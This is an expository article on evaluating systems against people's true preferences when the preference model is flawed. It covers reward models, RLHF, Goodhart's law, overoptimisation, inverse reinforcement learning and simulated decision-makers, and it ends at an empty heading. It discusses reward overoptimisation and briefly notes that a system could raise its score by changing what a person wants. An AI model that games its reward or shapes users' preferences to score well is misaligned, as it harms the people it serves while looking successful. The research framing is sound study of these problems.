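# Measuring whether a system satisfies a person's true preferences when the model of those preferences is imperfect

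## What it means to score a system against a person's preferences

Many computer systems make choices on a person's behalf. A streaming service chooses which films to put on a subscriber's front page, and a chatbot chooses one of many possible replies. Such a system rarely has direct access to what the person wants, so it uses a model of their preferences, which engineers wrote by hand or fitted to data, and picks the outcome that the model ranks highest. Because the model will be wrong in places, a high score on it does not establish that the person got a good outcome. Checking whether they did requires information about their preferences from a source other than that model.

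### True utility, the preference model and regret

A person's *true utility*, U, is a function that ranks outcomes as the person would. People dispute whether such a function exists, and where one does, it is usually unobservable. The *preference model*, Û, is the estimate of U that the system uses. A *proxy* is any quantity that people optimise or report in place of U, such as a preference model's score or a count of clicks.

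Given a set of available outcomes, the system chooses the outcome x̂ for which Û is largest. What matters to the person is U(x̂), and the usual way to express it is as a shortfall, the *regret*:

Regret = max U(x) − U(x̂), where the maximum runs over all available outcomes x.

Regret is zero whenever the system chooses the best outcome, however wrong Û is about the rest, but a single error at the top of the ranking can make regret large. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) defines regret the same way for the simulators, translation metrics and AI judges that stand in for costly real trials. It is how much worse the real outcome is than the one the best available choice would have produced.

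Computing regret requires values of U, which nobody has. In practice, an evaluator scores the system against a *reference standard*, an independent source that stands in for the true preferences. Different sources record different kinds of preference. *Revealed preferences* are those a person's behaviour shows, regardless of what the person says. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that they provide reliable information only about choices people face in real life. *Stated preferences* are those the person puts into words, in a survey answer or an instruction. *Considered preferences* are what the person would choose with more information, time or reflection.

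Considered preferences are the best candidate for what U means, but they are also the hardest to measure. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi described a close equivalent, which he called "informed preferences". In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best one, when only A would work. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi conceded that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that no one can observe directly. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) raises a further difficulty. In unfamiliar situations, people often form a preference by reflecting, so an interviewer who prompts the reflection may help create the preference she is trying to measure.

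In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) used people's own later choices as the reference standard for scoring an AI agent. Each of the 267 people in the final sample chose between two lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The experimenters gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 the person's choices and another copy the written instructions. Both copies then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices got 74% right, and the copy with the instructions got 71%. The experimenters didn't tell participants that their new choices would be used for scoring, so that nobody would choose to match their earlier instructions. If someone misread a lottery in the second round, however, an agent that predicted the mistaken choice scored higher for it. The percentage also counts every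 mismatch equally, whether it cost the person a few cents or several dollars, so it does not measure regret.

### Learning a preference model from comparisons

For language models, Û is usually a *reward model*: a neural network that gives each output a score. Its training data consist of comparisons. People see two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the network has to recover scores that would explain their answers. The standard link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If replies i and j have scores r_i and r_j, then

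P(a judge prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

When two replies have equal scores, the probability that one beats the other is one half. A one-point lead raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that engineers typically attach a small output layer that produces a single number to a language model, then adjust the network to minimise −log P(the chosen reply beats the rejected one), averaged over all the comparisons. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score changes nothing, and a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, therefore advises interpreting a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it produces, unless one fixes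 the scale by convention.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, puts the reward model to use. Lambert describes three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the last step as a trade-off. The developer looks for the *policy* π (the rule by which the system produces outputs) that maximises

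average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the starting policy π₀, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The smaller λ is, the further the system moves from π₀ to raise its score. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside supervised instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Best-of-n* is an easier way to apply the same reward model. It leaves the language model unchanged, draws n outputs from it and keeps the one with the highest score.

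### Where the errors come from

Some error in Û is plain noise. Judges get tired, click the wrong button or disagree with one another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) works out the simplest case, in which the proxy score equals the true value plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, and the share of the apparent gain that is real is

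Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, an output that scores two points above average is on average only one point better, so the person gains less than the score suggests. But under these assumptions the true value still rises with the score on average, so this kind of noise doesn't make it harmful to choose higher-scoring outputs. Collecting more answers reduces the noise.

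*Misspecification* is an error in the form of the preference model, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four replies, a to d. Judges pick b over d 98% of the time, d over c about 94% of the time, and c over b about 64% of the time. These preferences form a circle, so giving each reply a single score cannot reproduce them. A Bradley-Terry model scores replies this way, so it is wrong even when fitted to unlimited data from these judges. On the paper's measure, comparisons between the two groups lean towards a and b over c and d, but the best-fitting scores for a and b are lower on average than those for c and d. The example shows that this error is possible, but not how often real judges have such preferences.

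Preferences also change, so a model that describes a person well in March may describe them badly by June. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the system can contribute to this change, because people form their preferences partly through interacting with it. If so, a system can raise its score by changing what the person wants. Comparing its choices with the person's later preferences would not reveal this, because the two would agree.

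### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, now the general name for trouble with proxies, comes from an observation the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. According to Goodhart (2006), in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*, a reliable statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the more familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

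Both versions sound like a prediction that optimising a proxy always backfires, and that is too strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the proxy as the goal plus an error, and represent harder optimisation by looking only at cases where the proxy exceeds a higher and higher threshold. They distinguish four outcomes:

- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
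- Benign: among the highest scorers the proxy loses its correlation with the goal, yet the goal keeps rising.
- Weak: the goal stalls somewhere below its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

The effect of optimising a proxy for a person's goal depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors also tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that example, optimising the proxy harder brings the goal closer to zero.

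### An accurate model and a bad choice

Gans gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A system can produce three outputs, here labelled A, B and C. Each probability is the chance that the system produces that output before any optimisation.

| Output | Probability | True value U | Modelled value Û |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

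The modelled value is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature that correlated with good ratings in the training data. Output C scores the full 1.0 on this feature, while A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.3.

Suppose an evaluator tests Û in the usual way, by drawing two outputs at random, discarding draws where both are the same, and checking whether Û puts the better one first. The chance of drawing A and B is 2 × 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.4802. The chance of drawing A and C is 2 × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0196, and B and C have the same chance. Û orders A and B correctly but gets both pairs with C wrong, so its accuracy is 0.4802 / 0.5194, or about 92%. The correlation between Û and U over the system's outputs is also fairly high, at 0.88.

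If the system chooses the output with the highest Û, it picks C, whose true value of 0.4 is the lowest of the three. The best available output is worth 0.9, so the regret is 0.5. A system that ignored Û and drew at random would average 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743, an average regret of 0.157. Optimising against Û therefore more than triples the regret, even though Û is right about 92% of the time.

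The accuracy figure weights each pair by how often it turns up, and C hardly ever turns up. If each pair counts once, Û orders only one of the three correctly. An optimiser looks for the maximum of Û, so if it searches hard enough it will find C, however rare C is. With best-of-n on these numbers, the average true value rises from 0.743 to about 0.84 at four draws, drops below its starting point at nineteen, and falls to 0.47 at a hundred. This is *overoptimisation*, which means optimising a proxy past the point where true utility begins to fall.

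The accuracy of a preference model is thus different from the success of the system that uses it, and this gap is not limited to an invented example. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a small rate of pairwise error on typical outputs does not guarantee small regret in true reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to better language models, although most reward-model benchmarks report accuracy.

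An accurate reward model is still useful. Sriraman and Block also show that best-of-n is statistically optimal with an accurate reward model if one tunes n and measures success by how often the chosen output beats an ordinary one. The example above fits this result, since four draws do well and a hundred do badly. However, tuning n requires some knowledge of U.

Viola calculates how little an agreement statistic guarantees. With five candidates per task, an evaluator must order 99.5% of pairs correctly, counting each pair once, for its accuracy alone to rule out a regret above 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With fifteen candidates, a correlation of 0.9 doesn't rule out any level of regret. Even an evaluator that orders the candidates perfectly on every task can select the worst one overall, because the overall choice depends on average scores, and a correct order on each task doesn't determine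 the size of the gaps between scores. These are worst cases, and when Viola simulated random errors, the actual regret was between 31 and 180 times smaller than the upper bound implied by the correlation. Random errors are probably too easy a test for a system that searches through many outputs, though, because the search favours outputs that Û overrates.

This arithmetic requires a column of true values, and outside a constructed example somebody has to supply a substitute for those values. Each of the following cases uses a different reference standard as the substitute.

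## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

When a person's true values are not available, the easiest substitute to obtain is the person's own behaviour, because people make choices all day and nobody has to interview them. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. But an evaluator cannot work out U just by watching what someone does, and then score systems against it, because people make mistakes and the record of their behaviour does not show which actions were mistakes.

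### Working backwards from actions to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the system searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a policy, usually a person's, and infers a reward function that would explain it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Ng and Russell's 2000 definition of the task, which is to determine "the reward function being optimized" from measurements of an actor's behaviour over time. The reward function R plays the role of U here.

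Working back requires a rule that connects rewards to actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three that most of the field uses:

- Optimality: the person always takes the best action.
- Boltzmann rationality: the person takes better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total future reward the action leads to and the "temperature parameter" β sets how consistent the person is.
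- Maximal causal entropy: the person trades reward off against keeping their actions random.

With two options and β = 1, Boltzmann rationality gives the Bradley-Terry formula, so the usual reward model for a chatbot is based on the same assumptions about the human judge. Under all three rules, the person pursues what they want, and any departures are random.

People make systematic mistakes, such as putting off unpleasant tasks, misjudging risks and clinging to what they already own. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore asked what an observer could learn about a person's reward function without assuming anything about how rational that person is.

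### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's policy π into a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes everything that affects how the person acts on what they want, such as skill, bias, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R) = π. To simplify the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows π perfectly. The observer then already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing.

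Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π, so p(R) = π for every R.

Suppose Mara takes the cake rather than the apple in her office canteen. Three planner–reward pairs that predict this are especially simple to write down:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for apple | Account of Mara |
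|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | She wants the cake and takes it. |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | She would rather have the apple and always gets it wrong. |
| Indifferent: takes the cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She has no preference and takes the cake anyway. |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rational account degenerate because, when it covers everything Mara does, the reward function assigns 1 to whatever action she took in each situation and 0 to the rest. This implies that if she misses her bus, she wanted to miss it. The account sounds like common sense when it is applied only to a single slice of cake.

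Not knowing a person's rewards exposes a helper to high regret. Suppose rewards can lie anywhere from −1 to 1 and a helper has to pick one of two desserts for Mara. The worst possible regret is 2, when the helper gives her a dessert she values at −1 and she values the other at 1. A helper who knows nothing about her rewards can toss a coin, which limits the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other strategy does better. More generally, whatever the helper does, some reward function leaves it with at least half the maximum regret, a result Armstrong and Mindermann take from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. Since every reward function is compatible with Mara's behaviour, watching her does not improve that guarantee.

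### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When many explanations fit the data, the standard remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. This measure is the most general version of Occam's razor they know of.

Adding one instruction, "run the planner on the reward", turns a program for a compatible planner–reward pair into a program for π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The three pairs in the table are hardly more complicated than π, because each adds only a line or two to it, such as "give 1 to the action π takes and 0 to the others". They are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

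A sensible account of Mara is probably longer, because it has to state which of her actions are errors and how large those errors are, as well as what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann point to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that captures this bias needs the sizes of such effects for one particular person. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a reasonable choice, and the same person can change their mind when someone words the question differently, so these details don't follow from π. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible" that would allow a proof.

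Another part of the argument needs no such definition. For any pair (p, R), we can reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses the signs back before planning. The new pair predicts exactly the same behaviour and takes only a few more symbols to describe. Even if the sensible account of Mara were the simplest of all, the reversed account would be almost as simple, and acting on it would mean giving her the opposite of what she wants.

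The obvious fixes do not rule out the degenerate pairs. These pairs remain competitive even if we count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but it is easy to make new ones by using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people plausibly want and what counts as an error. Observation cannot supply these assumptions. In their poker example, Alice holds a full house, and only an unlikely hand would let Bob beat her, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and be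 judging his chances by his confidence. Both explanations fit her call, but their reward functions are opposites. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's hand would settle the question for most people, but only because they assume she isn't trying to lose at whatever she is doing. Examining her brain might also settle it, but only if one already knew which brain states represent "probability of winning".

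The theorem shows only that the assumptions needed to infer preferences cannot themselves be learned from behaviour. It leaves open whether someone with good assumptions can infer preferences quite well. The remaining questions are which assumptions to make and how much harm a wrong one does.

### Assumptions that would make the problem solvable

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the learning as a game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot can do well only by learning what the human wants, so the human has a reason to teach it.

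Behaviour that is optimal for a person working alone can be a poor guide to what she wants. In one example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that initially assigns equal probability to every split between the two values, and treats her choice as an expert's ordinary behaviour, then estimates a paperclip's value at 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items. But a robot that takes the mixed pair to mean that she values the two almost equally makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

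Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids the Armstrong–Mindermann problem by assuming in advance that the human knows her reward function and pursues it well. If Mara takes the cake out of habit, the robot therefore infers that she wants cake. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games that also relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. But the Armstrong–Mindermann theorem implies that the robot still needs some account of how her choices depend on her reward.

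Other researchers try to write the mistakes into the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) surveys these attempts. Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount the future hyperbolically, so they plan to be patient but give in when the temptation is close. Singh and colleagues modelled people who dislike risk. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data and ran into serious practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that a wrong model of the person can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. They also found that a biased person can be more informative than a perfectly rational one if the observer knows what the bias is.

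Watching harder choices can also help. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be how bad it is to treat someone who is well, and 1 − c how bad it is to fail to treat someone who is ill. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If a doctor starts treating at 10%, then c = 0.1, and she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment. If every patient were plainly ill or plainly well, all doctors would act alike and any value of c would fit their decisions. To estimate c to within ε, an observer needs to see a number of decisions proportional to 1/(p·ε), where p is how densely the cases cluster around the doctor's threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can still recover c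 when the doctor ignores some of the evidence, under certain conditions on what she might be ignoring.

Their set-up assumes that the doctor always prefers a correct decision to a wrong one, which rules out the anti-rational doctor. Few people would object to that, but the set-up also assumes that she knows the true probabilities, which is more doubtful. If she treats a patient whose real risk is 10% because she believes it is 30%, the observer will conclude that she fears missing a heart attack much more than she does.

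### How wrong the model of the person can be

Nobody expects a perfect model of human error. What matters is whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The result applies when the person chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, and any discrepancy however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its maximum possible value. This happens even though the observed actions are the ones this person was most likely to take. However, the proof constructs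 the person artificially, by adding narrow spikes of probability at exactly the observed actions, and real people are unlikely to behave like that.

The good result requires the probabilities to respond smoothly to the reward. The technical condition is strong log-concavity: as a function of the reward's parameters, the logarithm of each action's probability has a single peak and curves downwards at a rate of at least some constant k. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Then

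expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average KL divergence between the person and the model.

The bound is proportional to the divergence, so every improvement in the model of the person tightens the guarantee. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on people. Ten volunteers flew a simulated lunar lander towards a landing pad, and the researchers trained a model to imitate their combined flying. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were skilled pilots could mistake the crash site for the target. The researchers then shifted the observer's model step by step from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation of the volunteers. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model did, and no small error in the model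 produced a terrible estimate. This is encouraging, but the task was easier than measuring real preferences. The unknown reward was a single number, the researchers knew its true value, and they moved the model directly towards the right answer. Researchers studying real preferences don't know which direction that is.

Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the observer's model of a person's behaviour leave the inferred reward with exactly the same best policies as the true one. No error does if the observer assumes perfect optimality, but many do if the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, essentially whenever the real person takes the best actions most often and the others at least sometimes. If the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error under Boltzmann rationality is a wrong value of β, because it scales all the differences between rewards together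 and leaves their order unchanged.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) then allow for approximate answers. They use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when both rank all policies the same way. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, so the two reward functions may be almost unrelated. The same holds if the observer is wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

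A tiny error in the discount rate can matter a great deal. Suppose a reward function gives Mara 990 for entering a certain room and deducts 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. If a reward one step away counts for 0.99 of its value, the deduction is worth 990 when she enters, so the two cancel and she behaves as if neither existed. If it counts for 0.98, the deduction is worth only 980, and she gains 10 from each visit. An observer who assumes 0.99 cannot tell from her behaviour whether her reward function includes these two terms. If her real rate is 0.98, whether it includes them makes a difference of 10 per visit, or 10,000 if both terms are a thousand times larger.

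Small random errors in the observed behaviour can cause a similar problem. Someone who very slightly prefers cake might take it 50.1% of the time, while someone who very slightly prefers the apple might take the cake 49.9% of the time. They behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences, so a small error can make one look like the other. This mistake would matter little to either person, but the distance counts it as a total error because it does not account for the strength of a preference.

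Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the plain distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward produces a large distance but changes no decision, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together and lead to opposite decisions. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. These criticisms are fair, but the two sets of theorems do not contradict each other. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every conceivable reward function, including strange ones in which a room gives a reward of 990. Hong and colleagues study average error when the reward has a known form with few unknowns. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results can disappear if the possible rewards are restricted to a set that still includes the true one. An observer who already knows nearly everything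 about what a person wants can use a rough model of that person's mistakes, but nobody knows that much about someone's preferences in general.

### Changing the person's answers to fit the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can be led to fit a preference model, since the model may never quite fit them. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a game where each move loses one point, each coin gains one, and reaching the goal gains 50. Suppose that in one clip the vehicle takes three steps away from the goal and collects two coins, scoring −1, and in another it takes three steps straight towards the goal, scoring −3. Someone who adds up the points in each clip prefers the detour, while someone who judges how well the vehicle is driving prefers the direct route, which will end up four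 points ahead because it leaves the vehicle six steps closer to the goal. Most RLHF systems assume that people add up the points, but in earlier research by Knox and colleagues, people's answers better fitted the model in which they judge the driving.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen model of preferences: displaying the relevant totals beside each clip, training people beforehand, and rewording the question. Displaying the totals and training people both brought answers close to whichever model the experimenters had chosen. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new game, the effect disappeared for one of the models, possibly because the participants were tired.

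Displaying the totals is only a proof of concept, since it requires already knowing the reward function being learned. Training people is more practical. But the game's points were fixed, so the experimenters could tell that people were reporting the same reward in a different way. Outside a game, someone trained to answer differently might be expressing her original preference more clearly or might have adopted the trainer's preference, and her answers alone would not show which.

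Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that such answers also depend on what judges believe about the system they are training. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly but may be fatal if it drives clumsily. Two judges who both want a quick and safe arrival will give opposite answers if only one of them trusts the car's driving. In their human study, priming people with different ideas of the system's abilities changed their preferences significantly. In simulations, training usually went best when the judges' beliefs were close to an ideal that reflects what the system will be able to do after training, and assuming a perfect driver was often a mistake.

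They also bound the loss in total reward, under simplifying assumptions that include noiseless answers. If the judge is wrong by δ about the value of one action in one situation, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an error of one point reduces total reward by at most ten points. This sensitivity is much milder than the kind Skalse and Abate found, because it concerns the trained policy's performance rather than the recovery of a whole reward function.

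### Whether there is a true preference to find

So far we have assumed that Mara has a reward function and that the difficulty is observing it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning includes this assumption in the rules of its game. Economists have argued for decades about whether it is true, and *Preference Identification* (2018) describes the two camps. Some economists hold that a preference exists inside the person, who consults it when choosing, and that a well-designed experiment can approximate it to any desired accuracy. Others hold that preferences are just choices, so it is meaningless to speak of a preference between two things if the person never chooses between them.

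The best argument that people have hidden preferences is that they can choose wrongly by their own standards. Harsanyi's patient, who asks for the medicine that won't cure him, is making a mistake, so there has to be something he is mistaken about. Advising someone in their own interest also presupposes an interest that their current choice may not serve. If preferences were only choices, a system that gave people what they picked would always have zero regret.

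Behavioural economists usually accept that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants, and they try to "purify" choices. They treat departures from rational choice theory as errors and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this implies a strange picture of a human being, as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. These economists explain the shell in detail, but they assume that the inner agent is rational without giving a psychological account of it.

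The objection is strongest when a choice depends on something trivial. Suppose Mara takes cake when the canteen puts cake at the front of the counter, and an apple when apples are at the front. She knows how both taste and how they affect her health, and she has made no error of logic. A purifier wants to remove the influence of the display and find what she prefers without it. But she may have no preference between cake and apples that is independent of how they are displayed, in which case better reasoning would not uncover one.

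*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without assuming that people have a flawlessly rational inner agent. It treats rationality as a standard of coherence among a person's attitudes. If Mara thinks that the layout of a counter is no reason to eat cake, her choices conflict with that belief, which is enough to call at least one of them a mistake. This seems right, but coherence alone doesn't determine which choice she should give up.

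*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles that economists would like to keep. The first, consumer sovereignty, is that people's own choices determine what is good for them. The second is that what is good for a person does not depend on irrelevant context. An economist cannot apply both principles to Mara while her choice changes with the counter, and the schools of behavioural economics differ mainly in which one they keep.

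Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and reject preferences as the target for AI systems. Their best argument is that people construct preferences from values, reasons and social norms, which a ranking of outcomes discards. Someone who must choose between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may find that the two values have no common scale, in which case there is no complete ranking for a function U to represent. A consistent set of preferences can also be unacceptable. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards.

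An evaluator could check a system against standards like these without knowing anyone's reward function, which is an advantage given Armstrong and Mindermann's result. But the evaluator would not be measuring whether the system satisfies a person's preferences. An assistant might meet every standard for its role and still give Mara the dessert she didn't want, and the evaluator would need a view about what she did want to call that a shortfall.

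## Simulated decision-makers whose preferences are known

An evaluator who cannot find out what a real person wants can simulate a person whose preferences are known. The evaluator writes down a utility function U and a program that answers questions as someone with that U would. The system under test receives only the answers, not U. Once it has made its choice, the evaluator uses U to score that choice. Researchers in *interactive multiobjective optimisation*, which deals with choices between conflicting goals, have tested their methods this way since at least the 1990s.

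### Searching among trade-offs

Suppose Mara is looking for a flat and wants a low rent and a short commute. Each flat gets a score from 0 to 1 on each objective, and higher is better. One flat *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A flat that scores (0.6, 0.6) dominates one that scores (0.5, 0.5), so someone who cares only about rent and commute has no reason to take the second. A flat is *Pareto optimal* if no available flat dominates it. If the available flats score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), all three are Pareto optimal, and which one is best depends on how Mara weighs rent against commuting.

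Mara can simply look at three flats. An engineer who designs a car body has far more to look at, because the number of solutions it takes to cover all the possible trade-offs grows exponentially with the number of objectives. An interactive method therefore shows the person a few solutions at a time, in a loop:

1. Search: the program generates many solutions and improves them, often with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of solutions and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones.
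2. Question: the person ranks a handful of these solutions, or says which is best.
3. Update: the program fits a preference model Û to the answers.
4. Further search: the program uses Û to decide which solutions to keep and improve, then returns to step 2.

*Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021) divides the person's side of this process into two phases. In the learning phase, Mara finds out what is available and how much more rent she would have to pay for a shorter commute, and she may change her mind about what she wants. In the decision phase, she narrows the search to the solution she prefers most.

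Comparing two such methods using real people is hard. If Mara tries both on the same problem, she brings to the second what she learned from the first. A fair comparison requires many people who use the methods in different orders. They should also know the subject and care about the result, and few experts have time to take part.

### A program that answers for the person

*Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO* (López-Ibáñez and Knowles, 2015) proposed a standard replacement for the person, called the *machine decision-maker*. The simplest version would calculate U for each solution on display and report the true ranking. Real people are less consistent, so the paper added imperfections taken from earlier models of human bias. In Theodor Stewart's 1996 model, for example, the person judges partly by criteria that the optimiser's model leaves out. These imperfections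 affect only the machine decision-maker's answers. When the search ends, the researcher scores the final solution on U itself.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the researcher writes both the simulated decision-maker's reward function and its planner, so she knows which answers were mistakes. The algorithm is given only the answers. She can also repeat the same interaction as often as she likes and change one bias at a time. López-Ibáñez and Knowles tested one interactive algorithm this way on eight problems with five or seven objectives, using three rounds of questions and ten runs per problem. Experiments on chatbots use the same idea on a larger scale, with gold reward models in place of human judges.

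The result depends on the U the researcher chooses. Many experiments use a weighted average of the objectives, or a Chebyshev function, which scores a solution only by its worst weighted shortfall from the ideal. The choice between them affects how hard the search is. *On the Impact of Utility Functions in Interactive Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* proves that a weighted average turns certain problems into ordinary single-objective ones, and that an interactive algorithm can take exponentially long on some instances with a Chebyshev function.

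Neither function looks much like human judgement. Behavioural economists often describe people as judging outcomes against a reference level. A small change matters a great deal near that level but hardly matters far above or below it, so a graph of value against score is S-shaped, or *sigmoid*. Suppose Mara's reference level is 0.5 on both objectives, and a score s is worth 1 / (1 + e^(−20(s − 0.5))) to her. Flats that score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6) both have an average score of 0.6, but their average value to her is about 0.51 and 0.88 respectively. A commute score of 0.3 is nearly worthless to her, and the first flat's very low rent cannot make up for it. An optimiser that assumes she weights the two scores equally and averages them would treat the flats as equally good.

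Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles tested two leading algorithms using a machine decision-maker with a sigmoid U in *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms* (2021). On well-known test problems with only two or three objectives, the algorithms did not consistently find the decision-maker's most preferred solution. *On Benchmarking Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Algorithms* (2024), by the same researchers, extended the comparison to problems with up to ten objectives, added simulated biases and inconsistencies, and again found shortcomings in both algorithms. A good score with a simple simulated decision-maker is therefore weak evidence that a method will work for someone whose preferences have a more realistic shape.

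### Objectives missing from the list

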